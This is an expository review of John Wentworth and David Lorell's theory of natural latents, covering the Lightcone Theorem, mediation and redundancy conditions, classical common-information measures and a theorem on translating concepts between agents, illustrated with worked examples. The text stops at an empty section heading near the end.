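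The appendix to the review sketches a result of Wentworth's that works with a finite number of variables and does not need a chain. The procedure starts with n variables that together hold information about some target Y and removes them one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal loses the most information about Y. The total loss can't exceed H(Y), so at some stage the loss is at most H(Y)/n. If Y has 10 bits of entropy and there are 1,000 variables, at some stage removing any one of the remaining variables loses at most 0.01 bits. The hope is that interesting high-level variables are found at these plateaus, where each removal loses little. This isn't guaranteed, since a plateau can also occur because no information about Y is left.

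### The Lightcone Theorem

Wentworth introduced the Lightcone Theorem in 2023 to avoid relying on infinite limits. He had found that adding error terms to his earlier arguments gave weak results. The new theorem is an exact statement about a finite system after a finite number of steps.

The theorem concerns a network of variables in which each depends directly only on its neighbours. Let X0 be a state of the whole network drawn from its usual distribution. At each step, a resampler redraws some of the variables, no two of them adjacent, using the current values of their neighbours. Let XT be the state after T steps. According to the theorem, any sets of variables in XT that are at least 2T links apart are independent given X0.

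This is because only a variable's immediate neighbours can affect it in one step, so after T steps nothing more than T links away can have influenced it. If two regions are at least 2T links apart, no random redraw can have affected both, so everything they have in common must come from X0. The name comes from physics, where an event's light cone is everything a signal from it could reach without travelling faster than light.

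XT has the same distribution as the original network, so X0 acts as a latent that accounts for all the dependence between distant parts of the network. Wentworth wrote that a year earlier he would have expected this to hold only approximately, and only for large T.

When T is zero, X0 is the system itself, and the theorem shows only that its parts are independent given the values of all of them. A larger T gives noise more time to erase detail, so less of X0 matters to the final state, but the theorem then covers only regions that are further apart. In a row of 100 variables, no two are more than 99 links apart, so the theorem doesn't apply to any pair once T reaches 50.

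X0 is also as large as the system it is meant to summarise. Wentworth proposed keeping only the part of X0 that affects the probabilities of XT, just as the Telephone Theorem keeps only the posterior. This gives the smallest exact summary, but it can still include details that noise has almost erased. He left open how to find a much smaller summary that is nearly as good, and how to write such a summary down efficiently.

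## What a natural latent is

The Lightcone Theorem gives a latent that accounts for all the dependence between distant parts of a system, but this latent can also contain a lot of information that the parts do not share. Natural latents must meet a second condition, which rules out this extra information.

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the idea with an art project. Alice draws random green and purple lines on a sheet of paper. She makes a copy, erases the purple lines from it and sends it to Bob, who adds random purple lines of his own. Carol has seen Alice's picture and wants to predict Bob's. She only needs to remember where the green lines are. The green lines contain all the information that the two pictures share (the mediation condition) and only that information (the redundancy condition).

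### Mediation and redundancy

Let X1, ..., Xn be the observables. A latent Λ is a *mediator* if they are independent given Λ:

P(x1, ..., xn | λ) = P(x1|λ) × ... × P(xn|λ)

Someone who knows the green lines learns nothing more about Bob's picture from Alice's purple lines, so the green lines are a mediator. The mediation error is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sides of the equation, averaged over the values of Λ. For two observables, it equals I(X1;X2|Λ), the information they still share once we know Λ.

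A latent Λ is a *redund* if each observable alone determines it, so that there are functions f1, ..., fn with

Λ = f1(X1) = ... = fn(Xn) with probability 1

You can read the green lines off either picture. In another example from Wentworth and Lorell, the observables are small patches of a photograph of a bike, and the redund is the bike's colour. Redundancy holds exactly when H(Λ|Xi) is zero for every i, and the redundancy error is the largest of these conditional entropies. A *natural latent* is a variable that is both a mediator and a redund over the same observables.

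Either condition is easy to meet alone. For two observables, X1 is always a mediator, because once X1 is known, X2 adds nothing about it. A constant is always a redund, because its value is known without looking at either observable. A mediator can therefore contain too much information, and a redund too little. As *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* explains, a mediator contains essentially all the information that the observables share, while a redund contains essentially only information that they share.

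Earlier work used a looser form of redundancy, which *A visual guide to natural latents* writes as two equations:

I(Λ;X1|X2) = 0 and I(Λ;X2|X1) = 0

These require only that, once someone has seen one observable, the other tells them nothing more about Λ. The green lines together with the roll of an unrelated die would satisfy them, although neither picture reveals the roll. The newer definition excludes the die roll. In the exact case, the choice of definition matters little because one can always remove such unrelated randomness. Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof that the same is true of approximate natural latents, then found a fatal flaw in it and marked the problem as open.

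### One part or all but one

The definition above is *strong redundancy*, in which any single observable is enough to recover the latent. Wentworth and Lorell began with *weak redundancy*, in which all the observables but one are enough, whichever one is left out. *Calculating natural latents via resampling* illustrates weak redundancy with a biased die, where 999 rolls give about the same estimate of the bias as 1,000 do.

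With two observables, weak and strong redundancy are the same condition, because dropping one observable leaves only the other. With three, they can differ. Let X1 and X2 be independent fair coin flips, and let X3 record whether they match. Any two of these determine the third, so the complete state of all three can be recovered after dropping any one. The complete state is also a mediator, because nothing is uncertain once it is known. It is therefore a natural latent under weak redundancy. No natural latent exists under strong redundancy, because any two of the variables are independent, so only a constant can be recovered from each variable alone, and a constant does not account for the dependence among all three.

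Neither condition fits everyday concepts very well. Strong redundancy over atoms is too strict, because nobody can tell from one atom whether it belongs to a dog or a cat. But one can ignore far more than a single atom and still recognise the dog, so weak redundancy is too weak a requirement. When a reader raised this problem, Wentworth and Lorell considered requiring that most random samples of 2% of the atoms be enough to identify the animal. The obvious version fails, because a more elaborate form of the matching-coins trick can hide a message so that any 2% of the variables reveal it but any smaller set reveals nothing.

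They usually solve this by choosing larger parts. A single dog may have three legs, so it is a poor guide to dogs in general, but two random groups of 1,000 dogs will give similar averages. Strong redundancy also leads to tighter error bounds, and Wentworth and Lorell now mostly use it. From here on, "redundancy" means the strong form.

### When an exact natural latent exists

An exact natural latent over X1 and X2 exists if and only if X1 and X2 are independent given the value of a deterministic constraint between them. If Λ is a natural latent, then by redundancy Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2) with probability 1, which is a deterministic constraint, and by mediation X1 and X2 are independent given Λ. Conversely, if X1 and X2 are independent given the value of such a constraint, that value is a natural latent, because it is a mediator and either variable determines it.

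A smaller version of the art project gives an example of such a distribution. Each picture can have one green line and one purple line. A single coin toss decides whether both pictures get a green line or neither does, and each artist tosses a separate coin for the purple line. The table gives the probability of each pair of pictures.

| Alice's picture | Bob's: blank | Bob's: purple | Bob's: green | Bob's: both |
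|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Purple | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Green | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

The possible pairs form two blocks, one for each value of the natural latent. Within a block, seeing Alice's picture doesn't help predict Bob's. The blocks share no row or column, so either picture alone determines which block the pair is in. Shuffling the rows and columns would make the blocks harder to see, but the natural latent would still exist.

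If Λ is an exact natural latent over two variables X1 and X2, each with finitely many values, then X1 and X2 are independent given Λ = λ. Every value of X1 that is possible under λ can therefore occur with every value of X2 that is possible under λ. By redundancy, no value of either variable is possible under two different values of Λ.

The table needs zeros because an exact natural latent can carry information only if some combinations of values are impossible. If every value of X1 could occur with every value of X2, there would be only one block, and Λ would be a constant. A constant mediates only between variables that are already independent. Wentworth and Lorell make the same point in a comment on the temperature of a gas, where they note that if one region shows 10 °C, the probability that another shows 20 °C has to be almost zero.

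### Two bits that agree 90% of the time

Let X1 and X2 be fair bits that agree 90% of the time, so 00 and 11 each have probability 45%, and 01 and 10 each have probability 5%. All four combinations are possible, so the only redund is a constant. The constant is not a mediator because the bits are not independent, so no exact natural latent exists.

One can still measure how far each candidate falls short:

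- If Λ is X1, there is no mediation error, but someone who sees only X2 has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about Λ. This is the redundancy error.
- If Λ is a constant, there is no redundancy error, but Λ explains none of the dependence between the bits. The mediation error is their full mutual information, 0.53 bits.

The two errors add up to one bit because X1 has one bit of entropy, which divides into the part shared with X2 and the part that isn't. In general, as a latent's entropy grows, the best achievable mediation error can only fall and the best achievable redundancy error can only rise, according to *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable*.

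A hidden variable can satisfy redundancy better than X1 does while still satisfying mediation. Suppose both bits copy a hidden fair coin, each with an independent error rate of about 5.3%. The bits then agree 90% of the time, as before, and the coin accounts for all of their dependence. Seeing either bit leaves 0.30 bits of uncertainty about the coin, compared with the 0.47 bits of uncertainty about X1 that remain after seeing X2.

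Making the bits agree more often reduces these errors but does not produce an exact natural latent. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* gives the example of two bits that agree 99.5% of the time. Their mutual information is 0.955 bits, but all four combinations of values are still possible.

### How the two theories fit together

Under the Telephone Theorem, information survives a step without loss when fn(Mn) = fn+1(Mn+1) with probability 1. This common value carries the preserved information and is, in the language of natural latents, a redund over the two messages.

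The information that survives along a chain need not be a mediator. In the earlier chain, where one bit stays the same and another flips 10% of the time, the copied bit is a redund over any two messages. But the noisy bits in successive messages share 0.53 bits of information, so the copied bit has a mediation error of 0.53 bits. The theorem covers only the information that messages carry about the source, while neighbouring messages can also share recent details that will soon fade.

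When mediation holds as well, the parts share no other information. In the 2025 update of *The Plan*, Wentworth says that information must be redundant to travel any significant distance or time, and that if it also mediates between the parts, it is all the information that travels.

Noise can make the copied bit mediate between two messages if they are far enough apart. After 20 steps, the noisy bits in M0 and M20 share only 0.0001 bits of information, so the copied bit is almost exactly a natural latent between the two messages. Wentworth and Lorell call the general case *timescale separation*. A Markov chain has it if, over some number of steps T, one part of its state almost certainly stays the same while the rest retains almost no information about where it started. The unchanged part is then an approximate natural latent between the initial state and the state T steps later.

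To see why T matters, suppose the copied bit flips once in a million steps on average. Let Λ be its value at the start.

| Steps | Mediation error (bits) | Redundancy error (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.00002 |
| 20 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | almost 0 | 0.99 |

After one step, the noisy bit still carries information about its original value, and after a million steps the slow bit has lost most of the information about its own. Both errors are small at times between these extremes. Similarly, collisions scramble the paths of gas molecules in billionths of a second, while a well-insulated box may take hours to lose much of its heat. Between those two timescales, energy is an approximate natural latent between earlier and later states of the gas, even though the box would not hold that energy indefinitely.

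### Temperature in distant parts of a gas

The same reasoning works for regions of space. Take two well-separated regions of a gas at equilibrium in a fixed container, and let X1 and X2 be the positions and velocities of all the molecules in the first and second regions. Suppose an observer does not know the temperature in advance.

A cubic millimetre of air contains about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ molecules, and their speeds determine the temperature to within about two millionths of a degree. Either region therefore gives nearly the same temperature, so redundancy approximately holds. Collisions have removed almost all other correlations between the regions, so their detailed states are approximately independent given the temperature, and mediation approximately holds too.

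Temperature is only approximately a natural latent because estimates from the two regions differ in their last decimal places. It is also enough on its own only if the observer already knows the gas's density. Otherwise, the observer could estimate the density from either region, and the natural latent would have to include it. In their first account, Wentworth and Lorell used temperature and pressure together, which fix the density. An observer who already knew both temperature and density would learn nothing about one region from the other, so a constant would be enough.

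One reader objected that the regions may share far more than this. Suppose one side of a sealed room was warmer than the other and the air has since reached an even temperature. The laws of motion are deterministic, so the molecules can now be in only a small fraction of the arrangements that fit that temperature. An observer with unlimited computing power could in principle detect the resulting correlations. The objection is strongest when X1 and X2 together make up the whole gas. If they are two small regions, the correlations would mostly involve molecules outside both. Still, mediation depends on the probability distribution, and therefore on what the observer knows and can calculate.

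### Donuts from three boxes

Rimon, another reader, tested the definition with an example about donuts. Each day three boxes arrive at an office, and someone takes a donut from each. The ratio of big to small donuts is the same in all three boxes. Boxes 1 and 2 also have the same ratio of vanilla to chocolate, but box 3 does not. Rimon asked whether the extra similarity between the first two boxes means there is no natural latent, even though all three share the same size ratio.

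Someone who already knew all the proportions would treat the three draws as independent, and a constant would be a natural latent. The puzzle arises when the proportions are uncertain. In a simple, exact version, a coin toss each morning decides the size of every donut in all three boxes. A second toss decides the flavour in boxes 1 and 2, and a third decides the flavour in box 3.

Over the three donuts, the only informative redund is size. But given the size, the first two donuts still share a flavour, so there is a mediation error of one bit, and no exact natural latent exists. Other ways of dividing the same data lead to different answers:

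- Over the first two donuts alone, size and flavour together are a natural latent.
- With the first two donuts as one observable and the third as another, size is a natural latent.
- Over the three sizes alone, size is again a natural latent, but over the three flavours alone there isn't one.

The form of redundancy matters too. Under weak redundancy, size together with the flavour of the first two boxes is a natural latent over all three donuts, because dropping any one donut leaves at least one of the first two, which reveals both size and flavour.

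In the discussion, one commenter proposed separating size from flavour, but then noticed that this strategy is too permissive, because almost everything is slightly correlated and a determined search could find some shared aspect of nearly any collection. A useful method should find the concept of a tree when given 1,000 trees, but find nothing when given an assortment of trees, car tyres, hydrogen atoms and philosophy papers. Another suggestion was to rely on physical location. Causes act locally and an observer's senses are in particular places, so small regions of space and time are the obvious parts to start from.

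Locality doesn't determine how large the regions should be or how far apart. Wentworth and Lorell discuss the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each tend to point the same way as their neighbours. Neighbouring magnets affect each other directly, so there is no natural latent over individual magnets. Over large, distant patches of the grid, the natural latent depends on how strongly neighbours influence each other. If the influence is weak, distant patches are independent, so a constant is a natural latent. If it is strong, most of the grid settles into one direction, up or down, and that direction is the natural latent. Many different choices of patches give the same result, so the dependence on the division is less worrying here than for the donuts.

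### Common causes and sufficient statistics

A natural latent need not be a common cause. If one screen displays a random bit and a second screen copies it, nothing separate causes both displays, but the bit they show is a natural latent. This is possible because the definition is about probabilities, not the direction of causation. Some common causes are also not natural latents. If two bits each copy a hidden coin flip with occasional mistakes, the flip causes both bits and accounts for all of their dependence, but neither bit determines how the coin landed.

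A minimal sufficient statistic of X1 for X2 is the smallest summary of X1 that keeps everything useful for predicting X2. It is a function of X1 and always a mediator, but X2 may not determine it. For the bits that agree 90% of the time, X1 = 0 and X1 = 1 lead to different predictions, so the statistic is X1 itself, which has a redundancy error of 0.47 bits.

If Λ is an exact natural latent, predicting X2 from X1 requires knowing only which block of the table the pair is in, and different blocks lead to different predictions. The minimal sufficient statistic therefore carries the same information as Λ, whether one uses X1 to predict X2 or X2 to predict X1. To test whether an exact natural latent exists, one can calculate the statistic from X1, since the latent exists if and only if X2 also determines that statistic.

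### The common information of Gács and Körner and of Wyner

The Gács–Körner common information, which appeared earlier as a limit on lossless messages, is the entropy of the largest redund. The documentation for dit, an information theory package, explains it as a game. Each player sees one variable and must write down the same symbol as the others, without communicating. The players want their symbol to be as unpredictable as possible, and its entropy under the best strategy is the common information.

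Even slight noise can reduce this measure to zero. In *Gács-Körner Common Information Variational Autoencoder*, Kleinman, Achille and colleagues propose a more general measure that can be estimated from samples.

Aaron Wyner's common information, from 1975, is the smallest value of I(X1,X2;W) for any mediator W. It measures how much information W must carry about the variables to explain their dependence completely. The measure also has uses in computer science. A mediator with r values splits a table of joint probabilities into r simpler tables, in each of which the variables are independent. Braun, Jain and colleagues (2016), in *Information-theoretic approximations of the nonnegative rank*, study Wyner's measure as a way to bound the smallest possible r.

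Mutual information always lies between the two. If a redund R is a function of each variable, the variables share at least the H(R) bits that it contains. If W is a mediator, then X1 → W → X2 is a Markov chain, and by the data-processing inequality W holds at least as much information about X1 as X2 does. So

H(R) ≤ I(X1;X2) ≤ I(X1,X2;W)

for every redund R and every mediator W. A natural latent Λ can take the place of both R and W. Since X1 determines Λ, the right-hand side is then H(Λ), the same as the left, and all three quantities have to be equal.

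| Pair of variables | Gács–Körner | Mutual information | Wyner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures with one possible green line | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Bits that agree 90% of the time | 0 bits | 0.53 bits | 0.87 bits |
| Successive messages with a copied bit and a noisy bit | 1 bit | 1.53 bits | 1.87 bits |

Wyner's measure can exceed mutual information because an explanation may have to include things that neither observer can see. A comment under *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* gives the example of an elephant in a room with two cameras, one showing its front and the other its back. Explaining everything the pictures have in common may require the elephant's exact position, which neither picture reveals.

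The gap on the other side measures how far the largest redund is from being a natural latent. If K is the largest redund, then

I(X1;X2) = H(K) + I(X1;X2|K)

and the last term is K's mediation error. An exact natural latent therefore exists if and only if the Gács–Körner common information equals the mutual information. For the successive messages, K is the copied bit, and the 0.53 bits it fails to explain are the information that the noisy bits share.

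## What a natural latent guarantees

A mediator contains everything the observables share, and a redund contains only what they share. Anyone who knows a mediator should therefore be able to work out any redund, even if the two come from different models. Wentworth and Lorell prove this, and their guarantee about translating one agent's concepts into another's follows in a few lines.

### Any mediator determines any redund

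Let Λ be a mediator over X1 and X2, and let R be a redund over the same pair, so that R = f1(X1) = f2(X2). X1 and X2 are independent given Λ, so f1(X1) and f2(X2) are also independent given Λ. Both equal R, so R is independent of itself given Λ.

The probability that two independent events both happen is the product of their probabilities. Taking the event R = r twice gives

P(R = r | λ) = P(R = r | λ)²

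Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares, so given any value of Λ, each value of R is either certain or impossible. Λ therefore determines R.

In the art project with green and purple lines, Alice's whole picture is a mediator, and so is a list of every line on both sheets. The green lines are a redund, and either mediator determines them. But a redund doesn't always determine a mediator, since the green lines here give no information about the purple ones.

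### The bound when the conditions hold only roughly

The exact proof fails as soon as X1 and X2 give even slightly different answers about R. A second proof, in terms of information, allows for this. It starts by splitting the uncertainty about R given Λ into the part that X1 would remove and the part that would remain:

H(R|Λ) = I(R;X1|Λ) + H(R|X1,Λ)

The last term is at most H(R|X1), because knowing Λ as well can't increase the average uncertainty. For the other term, note that R and X2 together hold at least as much information about X1 as R does alone:

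I(R;X1|Λ) ≤ I(R,X2;X1|Λ) = I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(R;X1|X2,Λ)

The first term on the right is the mediation error of Λ. The second can't exceed H(R|X2), because X1 can't remove more uncertainty about R than X2 leaves. Putting these together gives

H(R|Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) + H(R|X1) + H(R|X2)

If the mediation error is at most ε_med and each observable leaves at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about R, then Λ leaves at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty about R.

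Wentworth and Lorell reach the same bound with diagrams. They start from the diagram in which Λ has arrows to X1 and X2, and attach one copy of R to X1 and another to X2. Each attachment adds its redundancy error to the diagram's error. The two copies of R are then connected only through Λ. Since they are always equal, Λ must determine R to within the total error.

No smaller bound would hold in general. Let X1 and X2 be two fair coin tosses, and let R be the pair of results. The tosses are independent, so a constant is an exact mediator. Each toss leaves one bit of uncertainty about R, so the bound is two bits, which is how much uncertainty the constant leaves about R.

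With more than two observables, the same proof works on any two of them, so the bound doesn't grow as one adds more. One can also choose the pair that reveals R best.

### Two batches of coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell work through an example in which Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 2,000 times. X1 is the first 1,000 flips and X2 is the second 1,000. Before she starts, every bias between 0 and 1 seems equally likely to her. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias is an exact mediator.

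R is the median of the first batch, which is whichever of heads and tails came up more often. The first batch therefore determines R exactly, and the second nearly determines it, because a coin that lands mostly heads in one long run usually does so in the next. The two medians differ about 1.8% of the time, and the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about R.

A rough estimate gives almost the same figure. A thousand flips locate the bias to within about 0.03 of its true value. If the bias is within 0.03 of one half, the median is close to a toss-up and has up to one bit of uncertainty. Otherwise the median is nearly certain. Biases in that range make up 6% of the possibilities, which suggests an average uncertainty of about 0.06 bits.

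With ε_med = 0 and ε_red = 0.058, the theorem implies that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. This bound uses the larger redundancy error for both batches, although the first has none. Using each batch's own error lowers the bound to 0.058 bits. The true value is about 0.041 bits, because the first batch's median is slightly easier to predict from the exact bias than from the second batch alone.

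The median is a deliberately crude summary. It is nearly a redund but a poor mediator, because coins with biases of 0.6 and 0.9 almost always give the same median. The bias explains much more, but a single batch determines it less precisely than it determines the median. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices*, a post from July 2026, points out that the second batch doubles the sample and so halves the variance of the estimate, which adds about half a bit of information about the bias however long the batches are. If Carol wants a latent that fully explains the flips, each batch must therefore leave at least about half a bit of uncertainty about the bias, and the theorem's bound for that latent can't be much better than one bit.

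### The smallest mediator and the largest redund

A natural latent is both a mediator and a redund, so it can take either role in the theorem. Because it is a redund, every mediator over the same observables determines it. It is therefore the smallest mediator, in the sense that every other mediator contains at least as much information. Because it is also a mediator, it determines every redund over those observables, which makes it the largest redund.

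Temperature in two distant regions of a gas illustrates both facts, if the density is already known. One can tell from either region whether the gas is hotter than 50 °C, unless the temperature is extremely close to 50 °C. Whether it is hotter is therefore a redund, and the temperature determines it. A complete record of how the gas between the two regions moved would also account for nearly all the dependence between them, so it is nearly a mediator, and the temperature must be recoverable from it.

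If two latents are both natural over the same observables, each determines the other, because each is both a mediator and a redund. They can differ only in how they label the same values, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. For approximate natural latents, the bound applies in both directions. If all their errors are at most 0.01 bits, each leaves at most 0.03 bits of uncertainty about the other.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that these properties would lead many kinds of learner to the same concepts. A system that predicts one part of the world from another through a limited-capacity stage benefits from storing the smallest variable sufficient for the prediction. A system that must handle faulty inputs benefits from tracking information available from every input. This argument about what training or evolution favours is plausible, but it isn't a theorem. A learner with spare capacity can use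 a larger mediator without losing accuracy.

### Translating between Alice and Bob

The translation theorem applies this to two agents, Alice and Bob, whose models contain different latents. It assumes that the agents agree on the probability of every combination of values of X1 and X2, and that each agent's latent is a mediator in that agent's own model. Bob's latent is guaranteed to determine Alice's, whichever mediator he uses, if and only if Alice's latent is a natural latent over X1 and X2.

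One direction is the result about smallest mediators. If Alice's latent is natural, it is a redund, so Bob's latent determines it because Bob's is a mediator.

For the other direction, suppose that every latent Bob could use determines Alice's. X1 is always a mediator, so Bob could use X1 itself as his latent, which means X1 determines Alice's latent. He could also use X2, so X2 determines it too. Alice's latent is therefore a redund, and since it was already a mediator, it is a natural latent.

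The second half also holds approximately. If Alice wants at most δ bits of uncertainty for every Bob whose latent is an exact mediator, her latent's redundancy error must be at most δ. Conversely, a redundancy error of δ guarantees at most 2δ bits of uncertainty.

Alice's latent and Bob's latent belong to different models, so calling hers a function of his requires a model that contains both. In the exact case, Alice's latent is f1(X1), and Bob's model already contains X1, so we can add f1(X1) to his model and apply the theorem there. In the approximate case, X1 doesn't quite determine Alice's latent, so there is more than one way to combine the two models, and the proof of the bound holds for all of them.

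The theorem partly answers Quine's problem, as the three models of two matching screens show. The natural latent is the bit that both screens display. In the first model, the hidden coin determines this bit. In the model with two hidden coins, the pair determines it, though one of them has no effect. In the model where the second screen copies the first, there is no hidden coin, but the first screen is a mediator and also determines the bit. The theorem establishes that all three models contain the bit in some form. The models still differ in what they postulate, and the theorem doesn't determine which is correct.

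The theorem guarantees that Alice can work out her latent from Bob's, but not the reverse. Bob's latent may contain a great deal that she has no way of working out from hers. In many cases, she doesn't need to. According to *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, people's goals are about latent variables in their own models of the world, not the state of every particle. If Alice cares about a natural latent, the theorem ensures that a more detailed model still contains it.

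Wentworth and Lorell apply the same reasoning to scientific theories. A scientist who works with natural latents can be confident that they will carry over to a later theory if the old theory predicted the two observables correctly and the new one has latents that explain the dependence between them. Temperature, for example, carried over. People measured it long before they understood heat as molecular motion, and a full description of the molecules determines it.

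### Guarding against every possible Bob

Naturalness is necessary in the theorem only because Alice has to allow for any Bob, including one who uses raw data as his latent. With a particular Bob, translation may be possible even if Alice's latent isn't natural. Suppose X1 and X2 are the two bits that agree 90% of the time, and both agents happen to use X1 as their latent. Translation is then trivial, although these bits have no exact natural latent. But Alice has no guarantee, because Bob might have used X2, which would leave 0.47 bits of uncertainty about her latent.

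Bob hardly explains anything by using X1, so one might prefer to exclude that choice. If both agents look for the simplest exact explanation of the two bits, they can both arrive at a hidden fair coin that each bit copies with occasional errors. They would then have the same model and could explain to each other what they mean by the coin, but neither could be sure how it landed on any given occasion. Agents who prefer simple explanations might therefore share concepts that are not natural latents. Naturalness is the right condition for a worst-case guarantee, but a concept that fails it may still be easy to translate in practice.

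This matters because people care about many things that their observations don't determine. Two short conversations with a friend may each leave real doubt about whether the friend is happy. The friend's happiness is then not a redund over the two conversations, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that another mind's explanation of the conversations determines it.

The assumption that Alice's own latent is a mediator is also necessary. Without it, she could get her guarantee by using a constant, which every latent determines because its value never varies.

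### Agreement on predictions

Alice and Bob need to agree only about X1 and X2. They may disagree about everything else, and Bob may know far more than Alice. But two agents who learned from different data will rarely agree exactly, and *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows that the guarantee can fail even when their disagreement, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, is small.

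In the counterexample, X1 is a string of a million random bits sent into a channel, and X2 is the million bits that come out. A working channel copies its input, while a broken one outputs random bits independent of the input. Alice assigns a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ to the channel being broken, and Bob assigns the same probability to it working.

Alice's and Bob's distributions diverge by about 50 bits in either direction, which is small for a system of two million bits, but their natural latents are very different. For Alice, the million-bit variable X1 is a natural latent to within about a billionth of a bit, because the output almost certainly matches it. For Bob, a constant, which holds no information, is a natural latent to within about the same error, because he expects the input and output to be independent. Each extra bit of divergence allows a channel twice as long with no increase in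 the errors, so no useful bound on the difference between natural latents can depend on this divergence alone.

Several readers doubted that this was a flaw. One argued that a small amount of evidence should be able to change someone's concepts completely, as when a short paper reporting a decisive experiment changes how neuroscientists divide up the brain. Alice and Bob also don't agree in any ordinary sense, since one is almost certain that the output will match the input and the other is almost certain that it won't. If the channel either always works or never does, watching it once would make them agree, because a million matching bits easily outweigh Bob's initial odds of 2⁵⁰ to one. The counterexample is more worrying for parts of the world that neither agent has tested, because no shared evidence has made them agree there.

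The post considers other measures of closeness, but the Kullback-Leibler divergence fits well with the mathematics of thermodynamics, which the writers hope to use later. The post also proves a weaker result. If both agents build their latents by redrawing each observable at random given the others, then what the latents imply about the observables stays similar when the agents' distributions are similar, but the bound gets worse as the number of observables grows.

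If Bob's latent determines Alice's with probability 1, it still does after either of them learns more, because evidence can't make an impossible combination possible. Alice could then send Bob to investigate and work out her latent's value from his, without seeing the observables herself. New evidence can weaken an approximate guarantee, because the error is an average over what the agents expected beforehand. In Carol's example, the bias leaves an average of only 0.041 bits of uncertainty about the median, but if she learns that the coin is exactly fair, the uncertainty rises to one bit.

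### Mediation in Bob's model

The second premise is that X1 and X2 are independent given Bob's latent. The latent must explain all the dependence he predicts between them, but this only has to hold in his own model, so he doesn't need to have found the real causes of anything.

Not every latent does this. In the two-coin model of the screens, the idle coin is a latent, but it explains none of the match between the screens and doesn't determine what they display. Its mediation error is one bit, so the theorem allows one bit of uncertainty about the display, and knowing the coin leaves exactly that much. Examining only this coin in Bob's model would wrongly suggest that he had no concept corresponding to Alice's.

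Models in which one observable directly influences another need care for the same reason. If Bob predicts tomorrow's weather partly from the season and partly from today's weather, the season alone does not mediate between the two days. The mediator must also include whatever else in his model carries information from today to tomorrow. Bob always has some mediator, because the observables themselves can serve as one, but it may be spread over many of his variables. The need for a complete mediator also determines which parts of a neural network the theorem can apply to.

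### A shared division into observables

Alice and Bob must also agree on what X1 and X2 are. Suppose both look at four-pixel pictures with two pixels in each row. A separate fair coin toss for each row makes both its pixels black or both white. Alice divides the picture into left and right halves. Each half shows the colours of both rows, so her natural latent is the pair of row colours, which holds two bits. Bob divides the picture into top and bottom halves. These are independent, so a constant is a natural latent for him. They agree on every prediction and both have exact natural latents, but Bob's contains no information about Alice's.

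Wentworth replies to this kind of worry that locality supplies a division into small regions of space and time. He accepts that this leaves some freedom in how to group the regions, but expects it to settle most of the question. In the four-pixel picture, locality doesn't determine whether to use Alice's division or Bob's, because both consist of connected regions.

However, Bob doesn't need to divide the data exactly as Alice does. If his latent makes small pieces independent, it also makes any two separate groups of those pieces independent. In the picture, a latent that explains all four pixels separately has to include both rows' colours, so it determines Alice's natural latent as well as his own. Alice and Bob therefore only need to agree on the small pieces, provided that Bob's latent explains all the dependence among them. When neighbouring pieces affect each other directly, explaining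 all of it may require a latent almost as large as the data.

Even for a fixed set of pieces, different groupings have different natural latents. The features all cats share are distributed over every cat in the world, while one cat's genome is distributed over that cat's cells. One reader objected that this gives an agent an enormous number of natural latents, most of which don't matter to it. A mouse, for example, needs to know where the nearest cat is, and the average features of cats are less useful to it. One answer is that a latent spread over a larger part of the world is more likely to matter to any given agent, unless the agent knows it will spend a lot of time near one particular cat. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but the theorem doesn't rank natural latents by relevance.

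### Finding the translation

In the exact case, the proof also gives a way to translate Bob's latent into Alice's. The method is to use Bob's model to generate an X1 that is possible under the current value of his latent, then apply Alice's function f1 to it. The theorem implies that every such X1 gives the same answer, so one sample is enough.

This works only if Alice knows which of Bob's variables make up the mediator and can run his model from those variables to the observables. If she can inspect the variables but can't run the model, the theorem doesn't limit how complicated the translating function may be. For example, if Bob encrypted his latent, a function from the encrypted values to Alice's latent would still exist, but she might have no practical way to compute it without the key.

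Wentworth and Lorell propose that agents who want to communicate should look for parts of the world that have natural latents, and use words to refer to those latents. They acknowledge that the agents would still have to do the hard work of discovering which word refers to which latent, over which parts of the world. Bob may have a variable that matches Alice's concept of temperature exactly, but she can't learn from the theorem which of his words refers to it.

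## Approximate natural latents and how to find them

The chance that a loaded die lands on six can be any number between 0 and 1, and no finite number of rolls reveals all its digits. Since strict redundancy requires each observable to determine the latent, the exact chance has an unlimited redundancy error. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, a post from July 2024, avoids this by using the die's bias only "to reasonable precision". Two batches of 1,000 rolls then give nearly the same value and are nearly independent given that value. The size of both errors depends on how coarsely the bias is rounded.

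### Rounding the bias of a die

Suppose we roll a nearly fair die 1,000 times, and let X1 and X2 be the first and second 500 rolls. The latent is the chance of a six, though a full description of the die needs five such numbers. We can estimate the chance of a six from either half with a typical error of about 0.017.

If the latent is the chance rounded to a step much finer than 0.017, neither half is enough to determine its last digits, so the redundancy error is large. If the step is much coarser, either half nearly always determines the rounded value. But the rounded value then omits information that the two halves share about where the true chance lies within the step, so the mediation error is large. The table shows both errors, assuming the estimates are normally distributed.

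| Rounding step, as a multiple of the typical error | Redundancy error (bits) | Mediation error (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.4 | almost 0 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 1.1 |

More rolls don't make both errors vanish, because the errors depend only on the ratio in the first column. Four times as many rolls halve the typical error in the estimated bias, so one can halve the rounding step and gain a binary digit without changing either the redundancy or the mediation error. If the step stays fixed, the redundancy error shrinks towards zero while the mediation error keeps growing. A longer run of rolls therefore supports a latent with more digits, but the error stays at about half a bit, so the rounded bias is a good natural latent only when the error is judged relative to the latent's size.

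### Two halves or a thousand single rolls

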